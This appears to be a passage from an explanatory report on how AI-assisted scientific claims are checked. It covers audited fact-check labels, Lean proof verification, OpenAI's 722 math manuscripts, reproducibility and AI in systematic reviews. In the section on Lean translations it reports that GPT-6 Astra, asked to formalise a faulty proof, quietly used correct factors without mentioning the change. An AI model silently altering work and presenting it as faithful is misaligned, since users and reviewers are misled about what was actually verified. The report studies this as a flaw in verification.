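Only the challenger can propose changes, and only to labels it disagrees with. The auditor can be an expert or another model. In the main experiment, the experts who had given the first labels also audited them. They knew that both their own verdicts and the challenger's could be wrong, but they didn't know how good the challenger was.

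The first challenger was SmolAgents, a general-purpose program that searches the web, running on GPT-4.1. The second was Huang and colleagues' own DeepFact-Eval running on GPT-4.1, and the third was DeepFact-Eval running on GPT-5. The last column shows the share of the 143 hidden test claims that had a correct label after each round.

| Round | Challenger | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Correct labels |
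|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial labels | none | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| First audit | SmolAgents | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| Second audit | DeepFact-Eval, GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| Third audit | DeepFact-Eval, GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

(Huang and colleagues also give the second audit as 86%, a difference of one claim.)

The whole collection took over 400 expert-hours. For the test claims, the three audits together took only about half as long as the initial labelling. The first audit took a little over half as long per claim as the labelling had, and the other two each took about 30% as long. By those later audits, there were fewer disputes and the experts knew the reports well.

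A team could save more time by auditing only some of the disputes. Huang and colleagues replayed the experts' decisions as if they had audited a random share of the disputes and left the other labels unchanged:

| Share of disputes audited | After first audit | After second | After third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 66.4% | 68.5% | 76.2% |
| 50% | 72.0% | 76.2% | 85.3% |
| 75% | 73.4% | 81.8% | 89.5% |
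| 100% | 80.4% | 85.3% | 90.9% |

Auditing three-quarters of the disputes gave nearly the same final accuracy as auditing all of them. In another test, requiring both an expert and a model auditor to approve each change made little overall difference. Accuracy was two points higher after the second audit and lower by one claim after the third.

### Which mistakes the audits corrected

Huang and colleagues also tracked how the experts changed their verdicts on the hidden test claims after seeing a challenger's verdict. The totals match those from the first audit.

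| Expert at first | Challenger | Expert afterwards | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0% |

When only the expert or only the challenger was initially right, the expert's final verdict was right about 81% of the time. This was more accurate than either alone, as the challenger was right on about 73% of these claims. Experts adopted most of the challenger's good corrections and rejected most of its bad ones. They did much better than the crowd workers in the Google DeepMind study who saw a model's reasoning and verdicts. Having already formed their own view may have helped the experts, and they also knew the subject.

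The audit corrected none of the 16 claims that the expert and the challenger had both got wrong. The procedure almost guarantees this shared-error problem. If a claim is false, they can both be wrong only by calling it supported, and nobody audits the claim because they agree.

Later challengers can expose some of these mistakes. After the third audit, 13 labels were still wrong, so the later rounds must have corrected at least three of the 16. A team could also send the auditor a random sample of claims on which the label and the challenger agree. This would take more time but give some idea of how many shared errors remain.

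### Models as auditors

Huang and colleagues then tested whether a model could replace the expert auditor. Each of the three checkers first judged the hidden test claims alone, then acted as auditor by comparing its own output with another checker's and choosing between them. In every pairing, the verdicts the auditor chose were more accurate than those of the checker it audited. When the two versions of DeepFact-Eval audited each other, the chosen verdicts were more accurate than either version's own, whichever was the auditor.

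A strong checker auditing a weak one did about as well as a weak checker auditing a strong one. Huang and colleagues conclude that the available evidence limits an audit more than the auditor's judgment does. If so, a team would gain more from a challenger that finds new papers than from a cleverer auditor.

This is encouraging, but the three checkers were not very independent. Two ran on GPT-4.1, two used the same software, and all three used OpenAI models. A model auditor can't correct a mistake that both checkers make, and related checkers probably make many of the same mistakes. The test also used the hidden claims, most of which contain a deliberate error that someone can confirm from a source. We can learn little from it about claims where the evidence conflicts.

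### How far to trust the 90.9%

The improvement is unlikely to be due to just a few reports. Huang and colleagues drew 20,000 random samples of 15 reports from the original 15, allowing repeats, and recalculated the accuracy each time. The smallest of the three gains, from the second audit to the third, was 4.9 points, with a 95% range of 1.4 to 7.9.

It is hard to say what caused the rise from 60.8% to 80.4%. The experts saw some claims up to four times, and a second look might have helped even without a model, but no comparison group relabelled the claims unaided. Rereading alone probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because the experts changed their verdicts far more often when the challenger was right than when it was wrong. Extra time on disputed claims could still explain part of it.

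A larger problem is that most of the hidden test claims were false by design, so labelling every claim unsupported would have scored higher than the experts did, even after the first audit. A challenger that persuades experts to reject more claims will raise their score even if some of the rejected claims are true.

The final score leaves room for this. The experts had 13 wrong labels at the end. If all 13 were on false claims, they caught 107 of the 120 planted errors and accepted every true claim. If all 13 were on true claims, they caught every planted error but accepted only 10 of the 23 true ones. In a batch with 27% unsupported claims, the first group of experts would be about 97% accurate and the second about 59%:

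0.73 × 1.00 + 0.27 × 0.89 = 0.97

0.73 × 0.43 + 0.27 × 1.00 = 0.59

The truth is probably much nearer 97%, because the true test claims were easy to confirm.

The other concern is that DeepFact-Eval ranked first on labels it had helped to revise. SmolAgents had also proposed changes, but SAFE, VeriScore and GPT-Researcher had no chance to dispute labels. Huang and colleagues skipped the audit step for these three because none of them beat DeepFact-Eval on the hidden test claims. No challenger influenced the labels on those claims, so this result is also good evidence that DeepFact-Eval deserves first place.

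### Safeguards

Huang and colleagues propose several precautions for keeping the labels reliable as they change:

- **Versions.** Every set of labels has a version number and a list of changes, and every score must name the version. To compare an old checker with a new one, researchers rescore both on the same version.
- **Hidden test claims.** A fall in accuracy on these claims would show that recent changes are making the labels worse.
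- **Expert re-audits.** Model auditors will handle most future updates, but experts will review the labels again once changes affect more than about 5% of verdicts, or 47 of the 944 claims.

They also plan to run an audit only when a new challenger is more accurate than the current labels on the hidden test claims. This saves money, but it will exclude useful challengers. A challenger that is 85% accurate overall could still be right about several of the 13 hidden claims that remain mislabelled, especially if it searches different sources. In the first audit, the experts were less accurate than the challenger but were right on 23 claims it got wrong.

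The re-audits are the most important safeguard, because the hidden claims can only reveal the kinds of error that somebody planted. The re-audits would work better if some of the experts had never seen the labels or the models' rationales, because the experts who built the collection have already accepted most of those rationales.

### Audits or double labelling

When the evidence is on the screen, blind double labelling is hard to improve on. Wang and colleagues' experts were 93.8% accurate under those conditions. If two such experts made independent errors, and a third equally accurate expert settled their disagreements, about 99% of the final labels would be correct. Shared misreadings would lower this figure, but a model could still add little. The labels would also be independent of any model, which matters when researchers will use them to compare models.

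It works much less well when experts have to search for the evidence. Suppose each expert catches 55% of false claims, a plausible rate for the specialists in Huang and colleagues' study, and their errors are independent. Suppose also that a third expert picks the right side in 80% of disagreements, about as often as the auditors did. The share of false claims they catch is

0.55² + 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 × 0.80 = 0.70

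After three audits, the experts had caught at least 107 of the 120 planted errors, or 89%. The audits added about half to the cost of the initial labels, while a second expert would have doubled it. This rough calculation suggests that a good search by a model can be worth more than another tired specialist, even if enough specialists were available.

Audit-then-Score is better for claims about a wide literature, where finding the evidence takes most of the time and few people are qualified. Double labelling is better for claims about a known passage or table, and for labels used to decide which of two similar checkers is more accurate. A team with a mixed batch can use both, auditing most of the claims and having two people label a random sample without seeing any model's verdict. If the audited labels differ from theirs on that sample, a third person with access to all the evidence can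 find out which label is wrong.

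## Where people still check, and where a mechanical test suffices

Some checks don't depend on anyone's opinion. A computer can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language or re-run the code behind a published number, and another laboratory can repeat an experiment. These checks don't need one trusted judge to certify another. But each tests something slightly different from the claim a reader cares about, and a person usually has to decide whether the difference matters.

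### What a proof assistant certifies

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs written as code. Lean, the one used for most of the recent AI results, works in two stages, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. A large program translates the author's code, including its shortcuts, into a very basic logical language. A small program called the kernel then checks the translation step by step. This check doesn't depend on what the theorem is about, much as an auditor can confirm that accounts add up without knowing the business.

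The kernel has had bugs. Programmers have therefore written versions of it in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Agreement between kernels is much better evidence than agreement between language models, which learn from similar text and make similar mistakes.

The largest test so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean code because a printed proof would be too long for anyone to check. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026),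 the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in it. They had worked through four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, had published that month:

1. **Is the formal statement correct?** It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same output file.
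3. **Does the code prove that statement?** Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement and found them identical.
4. **Is the proof valid?** Several kernels accepted it. Two of them come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one, assuming standard set theory.

Computers did nearly all the work for the last three, and only the first needed human judgment. The statement is one line long, and Alpöge hadn't written it, so he couldn't have made it easier to prove.

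Checking a newer statement may take much more judgment. In October, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists in a strict mathematical sense. OpenAI convened five physicists, who checked that the Lean version, about a million lines, corresponded to the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that on 10 November they said they were satisfied, but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

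Peter Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that this is the wrong theorem. He points out that the official description of the prize problem excludes this weak kind of existence unless the proof also establishes further properties of the theory. Edward Witten, who helped write that description, called the result a "very important milestone". Checking the code with a kernel can't settle this dispute, because the two could agree that every line is valid and still disagree about what the result achieves.

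### When the code proves something else

A Lean certificate also says nothing about the written paper that comes with it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example. The claim is that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

This is true because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1), a square times a nonnegative number. They wrote a faulty proof that factorises it as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. When a user asked GPT-6 Astra to formalise this proof in Lean, the model used the correct factors without mentioning the change, and the code compiled. Anyone told that the proof had been "verified in Lean" would have thought the faulty argument was sound.

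The same thing happened on a larger scale with OpenAI's proof, published in September, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. In one place, the paper claims to control a function using four extra derivatives, but the closest Lean theorem needs five and so proves less. In another, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues say the Lean code gives no assurance that the paper is right, though they don't claim it is wrong. Hansen believes the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

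The mismatch hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. But mathematicians also reuse the intermediate steps of a proof in their own work, and anyone who reuses the four-derivative estimate has to check it separately.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can faithfully translate every mathematical text into Lean, because ordinary mathematical writing is ambiguous. This doesn't prevent anyone from comparing a single lemma with its Lean version. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies, it found the missing derivative in under four minutes. A model can therefore help with this comparison too, though its answer is again an opinion that someone has to confirm.

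### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts about 372 groups of results, selected from about 4,000 problems it had given an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI warned in the release notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

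The warning proved correct within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. All three came from the group without Lean proofs, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

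That makes 17 manuscripts out of 722, or 2.4%, but the number depends on how many papers anyone had read closely. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes running a checker called OSVerify, in which one AI agent proposes errors and another tries to confirm them, on 11 of the manuscripts. In all 11, it found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had overlooked. Liu's group built the checker, and 11 papers is a small sample, but if the mistakes are real, many of the other manuscripts probably contain some too. A mistake can be anything from an easily fixed slip to a gap that invalidates the proof.

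Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thinks most of the results are correct or fixable but that some proofs will have errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without Lean proofs, which make up more than half of the total. Reading these is slow and often unpleasant. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

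Errors can also spread between manuscripts. One manuscript contains a claimed proof that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote about it. If either result is wrong, the proof fails, just as three papers failed because of one sign error.

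The formalised results are in a much better position. The most celebrated manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, which leaves little room for a mistake or a trick, and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the Lean check. Alpöge's later proof of the Riemann hypothesis also implies this result, because the hypothesis gives every zero in the disputed region a real part of exactly 1/2. The manuscript makes the same claim about a wider family of functions, which the certified statement of the hypothesis doesn't cover. For most of the other formalised results, people still had to compare the formal statement with the original problem. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed by 10 October that they matched.

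### Re-running code and repeating experiments

Few scientific claims are theorems. When a claim rests on data, the closest mechanical test is to run the paper's code on its data and see whether it reproduces the reported numbers. This catches typing errors, figures left over from an older version of the analysis, and results made up without running any analysis.

Rerunning a study's code can't show that the analysis was the right one. Suppose researchers testing a drug left out of their analysis the patients who stopped taking it because it made them ill. Their code will produce the same flattering result every time it runs. To find the problem, somebody has to read how the researchers chose the patients and know that people who drop out of a trial often differ from those who stay.

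An evaluation of Kosmos shows how much this distinction matters. Kosmos is an AI system from Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of FutureHouse. It analyses a dataset, searches the literature and writes a report that links each statement to code or a paper. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked independent scientists to judge 102 statements from three reports:

| Basis of the statement | Judged accurate |
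|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% |
| Published literature | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of several findings | 57.9% |
| All statements | 79.4% |

The scientists could test the first kind by repeating the analysis and the second by reading the cited paper. No such test exists for the third kind, synthesis statements, which interpret what the findings mean together, and Kosmos was least reliable on these. Judging from the percentages, there were only 19 synthesis statements, of which 11 were accurate, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Even the top of that range is below the other two scores. Readers with limited time to check a Kosmos report should probably spend it on the synthesis statements.

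Repeating an experiment tests more than re-running its code, because it produces new data. An invented example shows how much this can add. Suppose 10% of the hypotheses in a field are true, an experiment detects a true effect 80% of the time, and it reports a false effect 5% of the time. After one positive result, the probability that the effect is real is

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.64

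After a second, independent positive result, it is

(0.10 × 0.80²) / (0.10 × 0.80² + 0.90 × 0.05²) = 0.97

This calculation assumes that the two experiments go wrong for unrelated reasons. If both laboratories use the same contaminated chemical, the second result adds almost nothing. Two experiments can share an error just as two judges can, and the remedy is to change the method, the materials or the people. Someone also has to decide whether the new experiment tests the same claim. If a drug fails in older patients, the original finding in younger patients may still be true.

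Replication can also test claims about how a result was produced. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly all of its manuscripts came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Lean can show that a theorem is true, but not how the model found it. Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until outsiders can use the model and repeat the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

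### Medical reviews and cancer records

Systematic reviews have no mechanical check equivalent to Lean. Reviewers read thousands of titles and abstracts to find eligible studies (screening), then copy the relevant figures from each into a table (data extraction). Usually two people do this work independently to catch each other's mistakes.

In a joint position statement (2025), Cochrane and three partner organisations permit reviewers to use AI if they can show that it doesn't weaken the review's methods. The organisations require human oversight, and reviewers must report any use in which AI makes or suggests a judgment. Reviewers remain responsible for the finished review and for the decision to use AI.

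Some of the evidence now favours the models. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Cao, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared their own system, otto-SR, with the usual pairs of human reviewers. In screening, otto-SR found 96.7% of the eligible studies, while the reviewers found 81.7%. Both were about equally good at rejecting ineligible studies (97.9% for otto-SR and 98.1% for the reviewers). In data extraction, otto-SR was 93.1% accurate, compared with 79.7% for the reviewers.

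Suppose a search returns 10,000 studies, of which 100 are eligible. At these rates, otto-SR would miss three of them and the human pair would miss 18. Otto-SR would also let through 208 ineligible studies, compared with 188 for the pair. Discarding about 20 more studies later is well worth it, because a review can't recover a study that nobody noticed. Otto-SR's builders ran the comparison themselves, so other teams should repeat it on reviews in other fields before relying on the exact figures.

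Cao and colleagues also used otto-SR to redo 12 Cochrane reviews in two days. It found a median of two eligible studies per review that the original reviewers had probably missed. Two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost one. Changes like these could affect how doctors treat patients, so a hospital will want to know who is responsible for them. Good screening also doesn't guarantee a good conclusion. The best system in Jung and colleagues' test agreed poorly with Cochrane's reviewers when it had to find the studies and write the conclusion itself.

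CIViC is a public database of what the literature reports about particular cancer mutations, such as whether a tumour with a given mutation responds to a drug. Experts add entries faster than other experts can check them. *Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking* introduces CIViC-Fact, a collection that links claims from the database to the sentences in full papers that support or refute them. A fairly small open model trained on this collection did best, at 89% accuracy, ahead of larger commercial models that had not been trained on it.

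The researchers then ran their checker on real entries. They estimate that experts who start with the entries it flagged could find over half of all the errors by reviewing less than 20% of the content. If 1,000 entries contained 100 errors, experts who read 200 entries at random would expect to find 20 errors, while experts who read the 200 ranked as most doubtful by the checker would find at least 50. About 25% of the flagged entries would be wrong, compared with about 6% of the others.

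This saves a lot of time but leaves up to half the errors in the 800 entries that nobody reads. The researchers present the checker as a way to direct expert review without reducing it, which is sensible for a database that doctors may use to choose a treatment. If experts have time for only 200 entries a month, letting the checker choose them is clearly better than the current practice of working through the queue in order.

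### Which reasons for keeping people will last

One reason to keep people is to measure the model's accuracy. This becomes harder as models improve, because a small random sample may contain no errors. If people check n random verdicts and find none wrong, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a model is wrong less than 1% of the time therefore takes about 300 human verdicts, and showing less than 0.1% takes about 3,000. The people also have to be more accurate than the model, or most of the "errors" they find will be their own. Measuring accuracy only justifies checking a sample, and formal proofs don't need even that, because the proof assistant's kernel checks each one mechanically.

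Another reason to keep human checks is that people can catch mistakes that models share. This reason is likely to weaken, though it is hard to say how quickly. In Liu's number theory example, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Codex reviewed a paper for 12 rounds and found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found an error while running on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. So a different procedure can sometimes find, without a person, an error that several strong models miss. People also have blind spots, and in Huang and colleagues' first audit no expert corrected a mistake that the challenger had also made. Paying people to check for shared mistakes is worthwhile only if they have knowledge or evidence that the models lack.

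People will be needed for longer to judge vague claims, though fewer of these claims will need them. A model can already list the possible meanings of a loose medical claim and give a verdict on each. It can't always tell which meaning the patient intended, and neither can a second expert who reads the same text. The simplest solution is often to ask the patient. Where the author isn't available, or where the dispute is about which question deserves an answer, as with Yang–Mills theory, better reasoning may clarify the choice but not settle it.

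However accurate a model is, it can't take responsibility for a review as a doctor or an editor can. If the review harms patients, somebody has to explain what went wrong, correct it and accept the consequences. Responsibility is unclear for OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, which the company credited to itself without naming any human authors, according to Liu. Engadget said the company's new advisory group of mathematicians had confirmed the results, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group had not endorsed them. A mathematician who finds a mistake can write to the company, but has no author to ask what a step was meant to do.

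However, someone can be responsible for a result without checking every part of it. The head of a laboratory signs papers containing measurements she didn't repeat, because she chose the people and methods and can investigate if something looks wrong. An editor could take responsibility for a model's verdicts in the same way, by testing the model on a sample, keeping a record of the evidence and withdrawing verdicts that turn out to be wrong. Making someone approve hundreds of verdicts a day adds little to this and may only establish whom to blame for errors, because people tend to follow a model's verdict when they see it.

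### Where human checks can go

The case for dropping human checks is strongest for the steps of a formal proof. Human referees were never very good at checking long proofs. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After four years, a panel of twelve referees said only that they were 99% sure of it, according to Xataka. Hales then organised a formal proof, which was completed in 2014. Models can now write formal proofs much faster, and no panel could referee one that is 17 million lines long.

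Mathematicians will still read proofs to learn from them. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. That is a good reason to want a clearer paper, but not to doubt the theorem.

There is also a reasonable case for replacing the second human reader with a model in screening and data extraction, where people miss more than a model does. Two people work independently so that each can catch what the other misses. One person and a model should do this better if the model finds 15 percentage points more of the eligible studies than the two people do together. A team can test this with little extra work by running the model on a review it has already finished and checking every study where the model's decision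 differs from the reviewers'.

Short factual lookups may not need a human check either. On the simplest factual questions in Xu and colleagues' study, paying crowd workers to overrule GPT-5-mini whenever they disagreed with it would have lowered accuracy by more than 16 points.

None of this applies to the synthesis statements in Kosmos's reports, or to cancer records that the checker doesn't flag. Dropping the other checks would give people more time to check these. For example, a mathematician who no longer has to verify a million lines of Lean can spend that time on the few lines that state the theorem.
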